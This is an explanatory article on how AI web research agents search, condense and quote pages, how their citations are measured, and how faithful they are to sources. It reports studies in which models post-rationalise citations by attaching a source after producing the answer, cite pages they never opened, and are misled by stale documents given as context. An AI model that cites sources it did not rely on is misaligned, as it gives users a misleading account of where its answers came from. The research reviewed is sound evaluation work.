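# Faithfulness to sources in AI web research: quoting pages, citing them and reporting disagreement

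## How a web research agent turns pages into a cited answer

A web research agent is a system in which one or more language models search the web, read pages and write an answer with citations. The simplest kind works inside a chatbot and looks up a fact or two. Companies use the term "deep research" to sell the kind that writes long reports. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark built from requests to the search company Perplexity, defines deep research as breaking a complex question into parts, searching repeatedly for varied sources and combining the evidence into a structured report with citations.

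The citations let a reader check the answer against the pages, but the model that writes the answer often does not receive the original pages. Other models may have shortened and merged them first, and each time text passes from one model to the next, a qualification can be lost or a citation can end up on the wrong sentence. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* and compared the process to a game of telephone.

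### An invented example: the four-day week

Suppose a city has tried out a four-day week, and a user asks whether the trial raised productivity. The city, the trial and all the figures are invented. Three pages bear on the question:

- Page A, the council's report of March 2025: output per hour rose 4% in the 12 of 17 departments that completed the trial.
- Page B, a local news story of April 2025: "productivity rose 4%". The story draws on A.
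- Page C, a university evaluation of January 2026: a 1% rise across all 17 departments, with a 95% interval from -2% to +4%.

The interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the university's data, so the evaluators could not rule out a small fall. A and C can both be right, because they cover different sets of departments. A careful answer would give both figures and the departments each covers. It would not count B as a second confirmation of the 4%, because B adds no evidence of its own.

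### The stages from question to answer

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A query | A ranked list of titles and addresses, each with a search snippet (the few lines of text a search engine shows for a result) |
| Opening pages | An address | The text of the page |
| Condensing | The text of one page, or of all the results for one query | Extracts (passages copied word for word) or a synthesised note (a summary in the model's own words) |
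| Merging | Extracts and notes on one part of the question | A longer synthesised note that draws on several pages |
| Writing | The merged notes, and sometimes a plan | A draft |
| Attaching citations | The draft, with the notes or pages behind it | The finished answer, with a citation index (a number or code that links a statement to a page, or to a place on it) |

Products divide this work differently, and small ones skip some of it. Some also work on the question before searching. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, one model in ChatGPT asks the user follow-up questions, a model then rewrites the question and the replies as a more detailed prompt, and the research model receives that prompt. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an optional planning step, in which the agent returns a plan and starts work once the user approves it. In the four-day-week case,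 a follow-up question might settle whether "productivity" means output per hour or total output, since one can rise while the other falls when people work a day less.

The agent searches and opens pages in a loop. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the model has three possible actions: search, fetch a page, or stop. It chooses each action based on the question and the results so far. A search returns only titles, addresses and snippets, so the model has to fetch a page to get its text. If page B tops the list with "productivity rose 4%" in its snippet, the procedure lets the model answer without opening B, let alone A.

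The model's evidence pool is everything it has collected when it stops. Yu and colleagues write the last step as r = f_θ(q, D), where r is the report, q the question and D the pool. By the usual convention, θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set in training. In this very general formula, the report depends on the weights as well as the pool, so a sentence in it can come from what the model absorbed in training, even when D contains a relevant page.

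A page can run to many thousands of words and a report can need dozens of pages, so larger systems condense what they read. An extract from page A would keep the words "in the 12 of 17 departments that completed the trial", provided the model copied enough of the sentence. Because the extract comes from one known page, the system can cite that page. A synthesised note might read "the council found a 4% productivity gain". This is shorter and easier to merge with other notes, but it omits that the result covers only 12 of 17 departments, and it needs a citation index that every later stage must carry. In some systems, the search service supplies the first summary, a single answer that covers all the results for a query.

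Merging notes produces sentences that rest on more than one page. "Evaluations found gains of 1% to 4%" draws on both A and C, so it needs both citations. It also omits that the two figures describe different departments. The model that writes the answer usually cannot restore that detail, because it receives the merged note and may never see the pages. A person or a later stage would have to open A and C again to recover it.

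The last stage, adding citations, can happen during the writing or after it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish several methods. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means that a system fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers.) In one method, the model writes an answer without any documents, and a second step looks for evidence that fits. In another, the model reads documents first but writes without citations, and a new search finds sources, which may not be the documents it read. In a third, the model writes the citations along with the sentences. Citations found by a search after the writing cannot record where a sentence came from, but those written with the sentence may, though Wallat and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this.

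### One model or several

A search-and-answer chatbot can do all of this with a single model. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes three steps. First, the model decides whether the prompt calls for a search. The system then runs the search and returns the results to the model, repeating this if necessary. Finally, the model writes a response with citations. In the page's example, which involves a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date", gets back a Wikipedia page, and answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. Here, the quoted text includes the date but not the town, so a reader has to open the page to check that Shannon was born in Petoskey.

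Here the same model reads the results and writes the sentence. It can still misread the results or leave something out, but it doesn't rely on another model's notes.

A multi-agent system splits the work among several agents. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its Research feature, in which one agent plans the research and then creates others that search in parallel. Each of these subagents has its own context window, the text a model can take in at one time, and condenses what it finds for the lead agent. Anthropic describes the essence of search as compression. Hirsch and colleagues find much the same division of labour in the open-source systems and name the roles. A searcher condenses what the search engine returns, a researcher turns that material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the other stages and assembles the final answer. Some designs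 add a planner, or a reporter that drafts one chapter at a time. Developers may also use a small model for the notes and a stronger one for the final text. A separate agent can handle citations, as in the diagram of Anthropic's system that accompanies The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

Using several agents lets a system search more broadly, but it adds handovers between agents. Anthropic's 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation, and did especially well on questions that split into independent parts. Anthropic ran this test on its own models, which it has since replaced, and the result does not show how good the citations were.

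Long research does not always mean many agents, however, so the time a product takes is a poor guide to its design. OpenAI's guide to web search recommends one reasoning model for both quick lookups and reports that take several minutes. For reports, developers turn up the reasoning effort and let the model refine its searches as it reads. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* contrasts standard models, which answer in seconds, with a research agent that takes minutes and has a limit of two hours. It distinguishes them by process (the agent plans, searches, iterates and writes), not by the number of models.

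OpenAI's tool cites only the most relevant pages in its answer. A separate field lists every URL the model consulted. This list is often longer than the list of citations, so a page can influence an answer without being cited.

### Truth, support and reliance

Suppose the agent answers the four-day-week question with "Productivity rose 4%" and cites page B.

The claim is doubtful for the city as a whole, since the university's estimate for all 17 departments is 1% and its data are also consistent with no change.

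A cited page supports a claim if a careful reader would accept that the page states or implies it. B contains the claim word for word, so it supports the claim.

Reliance is whether the model took the claim from the cited source or attached the source afterwards. Suppose the model took the figure from an extract of page A, then cited page B because B's wording was closer to its own sentence. The model did not rely on B, so the citation gets a "no" for reliance, while the other two questions get a "doubtful" and a "yes".

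A model can report a false page accurately, which gives a wrong answer with a correct citation. It can also give a right answer with a citation that doesn't support it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" and has two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises its night-life. If it cites the night-life document, the answer is true but the citation doesn't support it. If it cites the other document, the citation supports the answer, but the model may still have produced "Berlin" from its training and then looked for a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text and citation whether the model took the answer from the document or found the document afterwards.

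Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a small change to a model's input can change which source it cites. They gave a model five passages and asked it who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then pasted four words of the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model still named Ledger but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger passage was still in its input. A reader can check whether a cited page supports a claim by reading the page, but finding out whether the model relied on it takes an experiment like this one, which changes the input and checks whether the output changes too.

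Whether the model relied on the page it cites matters little to a reader who opens the page and finds that it supports the claim, because the evidence is there however the model produced the sentence. It matters more to someone who takes the citation as a sign that the answer came from the research. Wallat and colleagues have law and medicine in mind, where the documents are complex and even checking support can take expertise. A model that writes first and looks for a match afterwards may also find a plausible match for a wrong answer.

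The word "faithfulness" covers several of these ideas, which causes confusion. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. They note that earlier authors used the word for support alone. Hirsch and colleagues call an agent's output faithful if it agrees with what that agent received. By that standard, an orchestrator that accurately repeats a claim a researcher agent invented is faithful, even though no page contains the claim.

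### Citation recall and citation precision

The two most common measures are citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements fully supported by their cited sources, counting only statements that need a citation. Transitions and summaries of earlier sentences usually don't need one. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Large evaluations usually check support with a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that decides whether a source supports a claim.

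An answer to the four-day-week question might have three sentences. The first gives the 4% rise in the 12 departments and cites A. The second gives the 1% rise across all 17 and cites C. The third gives the interval and has no citation. Counted strictly sentence by sentence, recall is two out of three, because the third sentence needed a citation. Precision is two out of two. If the model adds A next to C on the second sentence, recall stays the same, but precision falls to two out of three, because A, the council's report, contains nothing about the university's result.

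An answer can score high on both recall and precision without being true, and the scores don't show whether the agent relied on the pages it cites. For example, "Productivity rose 4%", with a citation to B, gets full marks on both. Neither measure accounts for pages that the answer should have cited but didn't. Source coverage does, by measuring the share of relevant sources that the answer cites. An answer that cites A and B covers two of the three pages but misses the only evaluation of all 17 departments.

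## How much of each page the model reads

A web research agent can answer from search snippets, read part of a page, or load the whole page into its context window. Snippets give the model very little to read but tend to leave out qualifications, as page B's does in the four-day-week example. A passage from the page is longer, and helps only if it contains the information the question needs. The whole page includes any caveats further down, along with a lot of irrelevant text.

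Developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. What a tool returns usually stays in the context for the rest of the task, so a long page takes up room during every later search. Anthropic warns developers that whole web pages and PDFs use up tokens quickly, and its fetch tool lets the model write code that filters a page before the text enters the context. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes an open-source system with three tools, which search, open pages and find specific text within a page. Without the third tool, the model has to scan a long document for the few lines it needs.

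Snippets help a model decide what to open, but they cause problems when the model treats them as the evidence. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), an agent chose which section of a document to fetch by looking at headings and 25-token snippets. Without the snippets, its accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, depending on the collection, even though it made more calls.

### Answering without opening a page

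In one example from *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's site and with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing paypal.com. That was wrong, as Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The cited article was out of date, so it would probably have confirmed the wrong answer for a reader who followed the link. Opening the article might not have helped Luna either, except by showing its age. Searching the company's site for Chriss as CEO favours old pages that call him CEO.

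The researchers built a set of 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, such as sports transfers, deaths, company results and new clauses in drug labels. A model that answered from memory would therefore tend to give the old value. Because each fact has a known old value and a known current one, the researchers could separate outdated ("stale") answers from other mistakes. They first ran Luna with OpenAI's live web search, then ran Luna and six open-weight configurations (models whose weights anyone can download) on frozen search results for 223 of the facts. For each fact, every model got the same ten results, always including the page with the current value.

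In live search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. On the frozen results, that share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b, and Luna's dropped to 9.9%. How much a model reads therefore seems to depend on the search tool as well as the model. However, the two runs also pooled somewhat different prompts, and Walters and colleagues do not isolate the cause. Most answers were still right. On plain questions, Luna scored 93.5% in live search, and the seven configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4% on the frozen results.

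The study calls a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer. A page that never mentions the fact doesn't support the answer, but citing it isn't unfaithful in this sense. Wallat and colleagues use the term differently, because their definition of faithfulness also requires the model to have relied on the cited page. A person read each citation before the study counted it as unfaithful. The rates below pool all seven configurations on the frozen results.

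| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.3% (8 of 632) |
| Unfaithful citations | 6.4% (62 of 962) | 1.6% (11 of 683) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

The gap was widest for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers based on snippets alone were stale, against 2.1% (1 of 48) when the model opened a page and cited it. The snippets contained the player's new club for 72% of the sports facts and the old club for 70%, so they contained both for at least two facts in five. The first line of the player's Wikipedia page would usually have shown which club was current. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new clause for only 8% of the facts, so a model that opened no pages had little information about the change.

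Stale answers and unfaithful citations tend to occur together. On questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. In those 27 cases, the linked page gave a different value from the model's answer.

The link between reading depth and error is partly observational, because the models chose when to open a page. The model that skipped pages most often, qwen3-8b, also had the lowest accuracy, and it may add errors to the first column for reasons that have little to do with reading. Opening pages also doesn't guarantee faithful citations. On the same frozen results, gpt-oss-120b opened a page almost every time but still had an unfaithful-citation rate of 3.6%, compared with 1.0% for Luna.

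In a controlled test, Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that named a player's former club and gave three models either the list of search results or the player's current Wikipedia page, pasted into the prompt. With the search results, gemma-4-31b endorsed the old club 14 times out of 50, each time without opening a page. With the Wikipedia page in the prompt, it never did. The figure for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, while qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Since the claims and the models stayed the same, differences between easy and hard facts, or between strong and weak models, can't explain the change. But pasting in the page also removes the competing snippets and the need to choose which page to open, so the test measures the benefit of having the right page in the prompt, which includes a little more than the benefit of opening pages.

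Forcing a model to read more may not make it read the right source. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested an agent on 540 questions that each had a single scientific paper as the answer. With keyword search, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, but in 277 of those the agent never looked inside it and answered wrongly. Li and Zhao then added a rule that made the agent look inside a listed paper before searching again or answering. The agent made 27.4% more reading calls but looked inside the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191, so most of the extra reading evidently went to other papers. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, as the agent gained 60 correct answers and lost 60.

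### When the page contradicts the model's memory

In the controlled test, half of qwen3-8b's errors remained even when the correct page was in the prompt. Researchers use the term "context-memory conflict" for a contradiction between what a model learned in training and the text in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from contradictions among retrieved documents and from contradictions within the model's memory, which appear when rewording a question changes the model's answer.

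Walters and colleagues looked at how old and new answers compete inside three open-weight models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. A technique called the logit lens converts the intermediate state at any layer into scores for the possible next tokens, which gives a rough view of which answer is ahead at that point. The researchers wrote prompts with a fact sheet that named a player's old club and then asked for the current one. They ran each prompt with and without the player's current Wikipedia page and compared the scores:

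Δ_new = score(new club, with page) − score(new club, without page)

Δ_old = score(old club, with page) − score(old club, without page)

If the page has the intended effect, Δ_new is positive and Δ_old is negative. For example, Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Near qwen3-8b's final layer, adding his page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered Barcelona. Across the players for whom qwen3-8b gave the new club, the new club's score rose by an average of 9.46 over the upper third of the layers, and the old club's fell by 7.39. Where the model repeated the old club, the new club's score rose by only 3.42 and the old club's fell by 2.41, so the page still had an effect but didn't lower the old club's score enough. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club was often ahead partway through the upper layers, but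 the old one overtook it near the end. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

This analysis describes the competition but doesn't test its cause. It also doesn't isolate memory, because the old club was in the fact sheet and presumably also in the model's weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) provides causal evidence for a related conflict between old and new facts that are both in the model's memory. Replacing the internal state at a single layer flipped the outdated answer in 72–85% of cases, so these models had the newer fact but gave the older one by default.

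The order of the text may matter too. A model that opens a page reads the question first and then a long stretch of other material. When Walters and colleagues repeated the whole prompt after each opened page, the models passed 41 of the 157 checks they had previously failed.

Memory also shapes what an agent looks for. In the tests reported in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), more than half of the agents' queries drew on ideas from the model's own reasoning rather than on anything it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested the agents on a collection with every supporting document removed. On average, they got 6.2% of questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search.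 An agent that searches mainly to confirm a guess can apparently abandon a correct one when it finds no confirmation.

Models should not always follow the page, because it may be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and gave models outdated documents on questions they had answered correctly without help. When not told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When told to follow it, they abandoned 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so their difficulty was in telling current documents from outdated ones.

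When Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was valid in one version and out of date in the other, the models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. A web page seldom contains that information, because its author couldn't know when something would replace it, so an agent usually has to find the newer page as well. Having both pages may not be enough either. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested facts in an agent's stored notes and found that an obsolete fact could still override the correction when the model received both.

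### How much text to give the model

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a model the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source it could cite. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 small enough to run on a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. Each question came from the title and abstract of a real paper, and the papers in that paper's reference list counted as the relevant sources. A judge model then checked each cited claim against its source.

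When the system retrieved its own sources, the share of cited claims supported by those sources rose from 0.45 when the model read 400 characters of each source to 0.58 when it read 1,500. Most of the gain came by 800 characters. When Chaganti supplied the relevant papers directly, the share rose from 0.37 to the same 0.58. A second judge model agreed with the first on only about 75% of claims, but its ratings showed a similar rise on retrieved sources, from 0.44 to 0.61.

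Source coverage, the share of relevant papers that the brief cited, stayed near 40% throughout. The search found 43.2% of the relevant papers, and the model already cited about 92% of those, so longer passages couldn't raise coverage much. Chaganti also tried repairing the finished briefs, which raised support but lowered coverage.

The first 400 characters of a paper are mostly title and abstract, and a longer window reaches different material, so the gain may come as much from which part of the paper the model reads as from how much it reads. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words. The result is evidence against using very short openings with one small model, but it provides little evidence about whole papers.

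An older study seems to point the other way. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, gave models Chinese search results, either as snippets of up to 250 characters or as full pages. They cut the full pages into pieces and gave each piece its own citation number. These are the results for the version of ChatGPT they tested, which is now several generations old:

| Input | Numbered pieces | Citation F1 | Sentences supported by their citations | Sentences supported by anything in the input |
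|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 5 | 67.8 | 75.1% | 84.7% |
| Full pages, pieces up to 512 characters | 11 | 58.2 | 72.2% | 88.9% |
| Full pages, pieces up to 256 characters | 20 | 51.3 | 65.2% | 86.5% |

Citation F1 combines citation precision with the share of supporting pieces that a sentence cites. ChatGPT's score fell by almost ten points when it read full pages instead of snippets, although the share of its sentences with support somewhere in the input rose. It was writing sentences that the pages supported but attaching the wrong citation numbers to them. Cutting the same text into smaller pieces lowered F1 again, so at least part of the problem was the number of pieces to choose from. That doesn't explain the whole drop, because moving from snippets to full pages changed both the amount of text and the number of pieces. For ChatGLM3-6B, a fine-tuned model, the share of sentences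 supported by their citations fell from 81.3% to 65.8% with full pages.

The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. In Chaganti's experiment, each source kept a single label however much of it the model saw, so reading more didn't make citing harder. The short excerpts also differed, because a search engine's snippet is usually picked to match the query, whereas the first 400 characters of a paper are the same whatever the question. The "full pages" averaged only 774 Chinese characters. Together, I think the findings suggest showing enough of each source to cover the claim, without splitting the source into more citable pieces than the model can keep apart. Neither study tested this directly.

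A system can show the model less text by selecting the most relevant passages instead of whatever comes first. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches over passages of up to 1,024 tokens and returns only the best-matching extract from each, roughly a hundred tokens long. The agent can then ask for the text around an extract. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the system answered 94.9% of 830 questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for *OpenResearcher*, which opens documents, and 84.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch, which has another model summarise them. Each of its searches returned about 3,400 tokens, compared with 3,700 for OpenResearcher and 26,300 for Tongyi DeepResearch. But the *CORE* system searched more often, and its context grew somewhat larger than OpenResearcher's. The questions had short answers and the document collection was fixed, so the scores measure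 accuracy and not the quality of citations.

Access to more of the document still matters. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) found that a tool for reading whole documents raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an older model, from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B, which opened a document only about once in every four questions, gained just over one percentage point. Vuong and colleagues tested the components of their own system with a 30-billion-parameter agent. Accuracy was 62.6% with whole passages and 70.8% with selected extracts, though the step that selects extracts also re-ranks the passages, so shorter text may not explain all of that gain. Accuracy rose to 80.1% when the agent could also expand an extract and repeats were removed. In the four-day-week example, an extract from page A that starts at "output per hour rose 4%" could miss an earlier sentence about the five departments that dropped out, and the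 agent would have to expand the extract to find it.

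## Summarising a page by quoting it

The most conservative way to condense a page is to copy out the passages that matter, which researchers call extractive summarisation. The alternative, abstractive summarisation, synthesises the page into a new note. Copied passages are easier to check because a simple program can compare them with the page, whereas checking a paraphrase takes a person or a judge model.

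A careful version of the procedure has five steps:

1. State what to look for. "Productivity" is too vague for the four-day-week question. "The change in output per hour, and the departments it covers" asks for the scope along with the figure.
2. Select the passages that bear on it, including any that count against the expected answer.
3. Copy each passage word for word and record the page's address and the passage's position on it.
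4. Search the text of the page for each copied passage. If the program can't find one, discard it or ask the model to try again.
5. Store the sentences on either side, so that a later stage can see the context without fetching the page again.

The fourth step is string matching. The safest rule is to ignore differences in spacing and capitals but not in words. Requiring identical characters will reject good quotes because of a line break or a link in the middle of a sentence, but allowing missing words may accept a quote that leaves out "not".

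### A page-reading tool from an open-source agent

Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent from Alibaba, reads pages through a tool called "visit". The main model supplies one or more addresses and a goal, which describes the information it hopes to find. A second model then reads each page, up to 95,000 tokens of it in the set-up that Vuong and colleagues tested, and fills in three fields:

| Field | Instruction to the second model | Purpose |
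|---|---|---|
| "rational" (evidently meant as "rationale") | Locate the parts of the page that relate to the goal | Presumably gets the model to find the right part before copying; the tool doesn't pass this field on |
| "evidence" | Extract the most relevant information and "output the full original context of the content as far as possible" | Gives the main model the page's own words |
| "summary" | Condense the material into a paragraph and judge how much it contributes to the goal | Helps the main model decide what to do next |

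Other developers have adopted the design. *QUEST* (2026) reuses the prompt almost word for word, and the version in *G-ReAct* (2026) calls for the original context "verbatim as far as possible". The looser prompt in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) also allows "minimally edited passages".

These are only requests, and Tongyi's tool has no equivalent of the fourth step. It checks the reply's format but not whether the evidence occurs on the page. If the second model rewords a sentence, the main model receives the altered version under the heading "Evidence in page". String matching would catch this. When the tool can't fetch a page, it puts an error message under the same heading. When the second model returns nothing usable, the tool cuts off the last 30% of the page and tries again, eventually falling back on the first 25,000 characters. The tool doesn't report the cut to the main model,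 and string matching wouldn't detect it, so a caveat near the end of the page can be missed without any indication.

Returning the evidence with the summary is still a good idea, because the main model then gets any qualifications that the summary drops. In the *RE-TRAC* (2026) experiments, the tool returned both to Tongyi models but only a summary to GLM models.

### How WebGPT and GopherCite enforced quotation

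The word-for-word check is older than today's research agents. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser through commands to search, click, scroll and quote. When the model quoted a passage, the browser stored it only if the text matched something on the current page, ignoring case, spacing and link markup. To save tokens, the model could give just the beginning and end of the passage. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored quotes, without the pages.

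People preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over those of human demonstrators who had used the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from. The first comparison is more relevant to quoting, because the raters saw the quotes and gave the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. For the second, the researchers removed all citations. Neither comparison isolates the effect of quoting, because neither tested the same system without the quote check. Nakano and colleagues report that the model still made some false statements, typically when paraphrasing or combining information. The check couldn't catch these because it covered only the quotes, not the answer.

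DeepMind's GopherCite checked quotes against the source as it wrote them. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had the model write a claim, a document title and a quote, with special symbols marking where each began. Within the quote, the software allowed only words that continued a passage in the source. Without this constraint, the largest model copied perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of training. Current models probably copy more accurately, but the figure shows why quotes need checking even when a model has been told to quote. In a later round, the researchers also penalised quotes that didn't match the source and quotes that were very short.

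The two systems quoted in opposite orders. WebGPT collected quotes and then wrote, whereas GopherCite wrote its answer first:

P(answer, quote | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quote | answer, question, pages)

The last term is the probability of choosing a given quote once the answer exists, so the model may pick a quote to support an answer it reached some other way. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not meant to show why the model gave its answer.

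Raters judged whether each GopherCite answer was a plausible reply and whether its quote was enough to support it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. These versions generated up to 64 candidate answers for each question, and a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) picked the one it scored highest.

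The baselines in the same study show how much depends on which passage the system quotes. The researchers took reference answers to the factual questions and paired each with a genuine passage from the relevant Wikipedia article:

| Passage shown with the answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
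| A passage chosen by a person, usually a paragraph | 83.5% |

All of these passages would pass a string match. The last kind is also longer, so some of its advantage may come from length rather than the choice of passage.

However, Menick and colleagues gave the reward model only the quote, not the rest of the document, to match what the raters saw. A quote could therefore score well even if it left out an important qualification in the sentence before it.

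### Choosing the quotes before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, kept WebGPT's order but tied each sentence of the answer to particular quotes. First, a model copies relevant passages from the documents, and a program drops any that it can't find there by string matching. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group and the sentences before it. The group becomes the sentence's citation, so the method doesn't need a later step to find one.

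The researchers compared this with a method in which the same model, an early version of Gemini, cited whole documents as it wrote. People checked the results on two tasks:

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Citing whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Quotes first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Citing whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
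| Summarising several documents | Quotes first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Choosing quotes first made checking much faster on both tasks but improved support only for question answering, which is closer to a research agent's work. The quotes-first method scored lower on support for summaries partly because it cited only about 75 tokens of source text per sentence. The whole-document method cited about 840, which gave raters far more text in which to find support.

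Of the 109 sentences that raters judged unsupported, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the quote or a neighbouring one. This happens because the model writes with the quotes highlighted inside the documents, so it can use details from the surrounding text without citing them. Choosing quotes first therefore makes it likely that the model relied on them, but doesn't ensure that it relied on nothing else. The method is also slower, because it needs more calls to the model, and raters found its answers slightly less helpful (4.5 out of 5, against 4.7).

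### What a verified quote guarantees

A successful string match proves that the quoted words occur in the text the program fetched from the page, which rules out invented quotations. It doesn't prove that the words mean the same thing out of context, that the selection is fair or that the page is right.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copied text misleads. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles and had people check the 1,600 summaries for five types of error. Their main example is an article that begins by saying most climbers on Mount Everest fail to reach the top but leave their trash behind. The article then says "That's why" a group from the Indian army plans to clean up.

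| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "she" refers to something different in the summary | Without the sentences about trash, "That's why" makes the clean-up look like a response to climbers failing to reach the top | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | The word has nothing clear to refer to | The summary opens with "That's why" | 15.4% |
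| Incorrect discourse | Joining passages creates a false connection | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word has lost the text it linked to | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | A summary of a story about an eating contest suggests that the wrong people won | 4.9% |

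At least one of these errors appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. Most were confusing rather than false. The two types that make a summary contradict or go beyond its source, incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse, affected at most 5.1% of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of abstractive summaries from the same news collection, which found that about 30% and 42% were unfaithful. Quoting therefore looks safer, although the studies used different definitions and all the systems predate current models. The systems also wrote general summaries, whereas a research agent looks for specific information. Hirsch and colleagues, using a narrower test, found far fewer faults in extracts made by two research agents.

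Of the systems compared, the one that took the first three sentences of each article made the fewest errors. Errors were most common in two systems that picked the sentences or clauses that best matched a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article. An unbroken passage usually keeps a pronoun together with the noun it refers to, so it is safer for an agent to use one continuous quote than to join several fragments.

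Software catches only some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote a checker for incorrect coreference. It missed more than half of the cases people had found, but 28 of its 32 warnings were right. A second program replaced the misleading word with the name or phrase it stood for on the page, which fixed 16 of the 28.

In the four-day-week example, a small cut can do the same damage. Suppose page A contains this sentence: "In the 12 of 17 departments that completed the trial, output per hour rose 4%." An agent could quote the whole sentence or only "output per hour rose 4%". Both quotes pass the string match, but a reader of the shorter one will probably take 4% as the result for the whole city.

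Quoting full sentences doesn't always solve this. The council might have written, "Twelve of the 17 departments completed the trial. Their output per hour rose 4%." The second sentence is a complete and accurate quote, but on its own "Their" has nothing to refer to. The fifth step of the procedure stores the neighbouring sentences so that a later stage can fill in the missing reference.

Fair selection is harder to check, because a reader can't tell from a quote alone whether it is one-sided. Someone who reads only a quote from page A wouldn't learn that page C exists. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it.

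Which passage an agent quotes from a page also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study covered only one model and a small set of journals, but it suggests that an agent that always quotes the abstract can overstate the authors' confidence even if it quotes them exactly.

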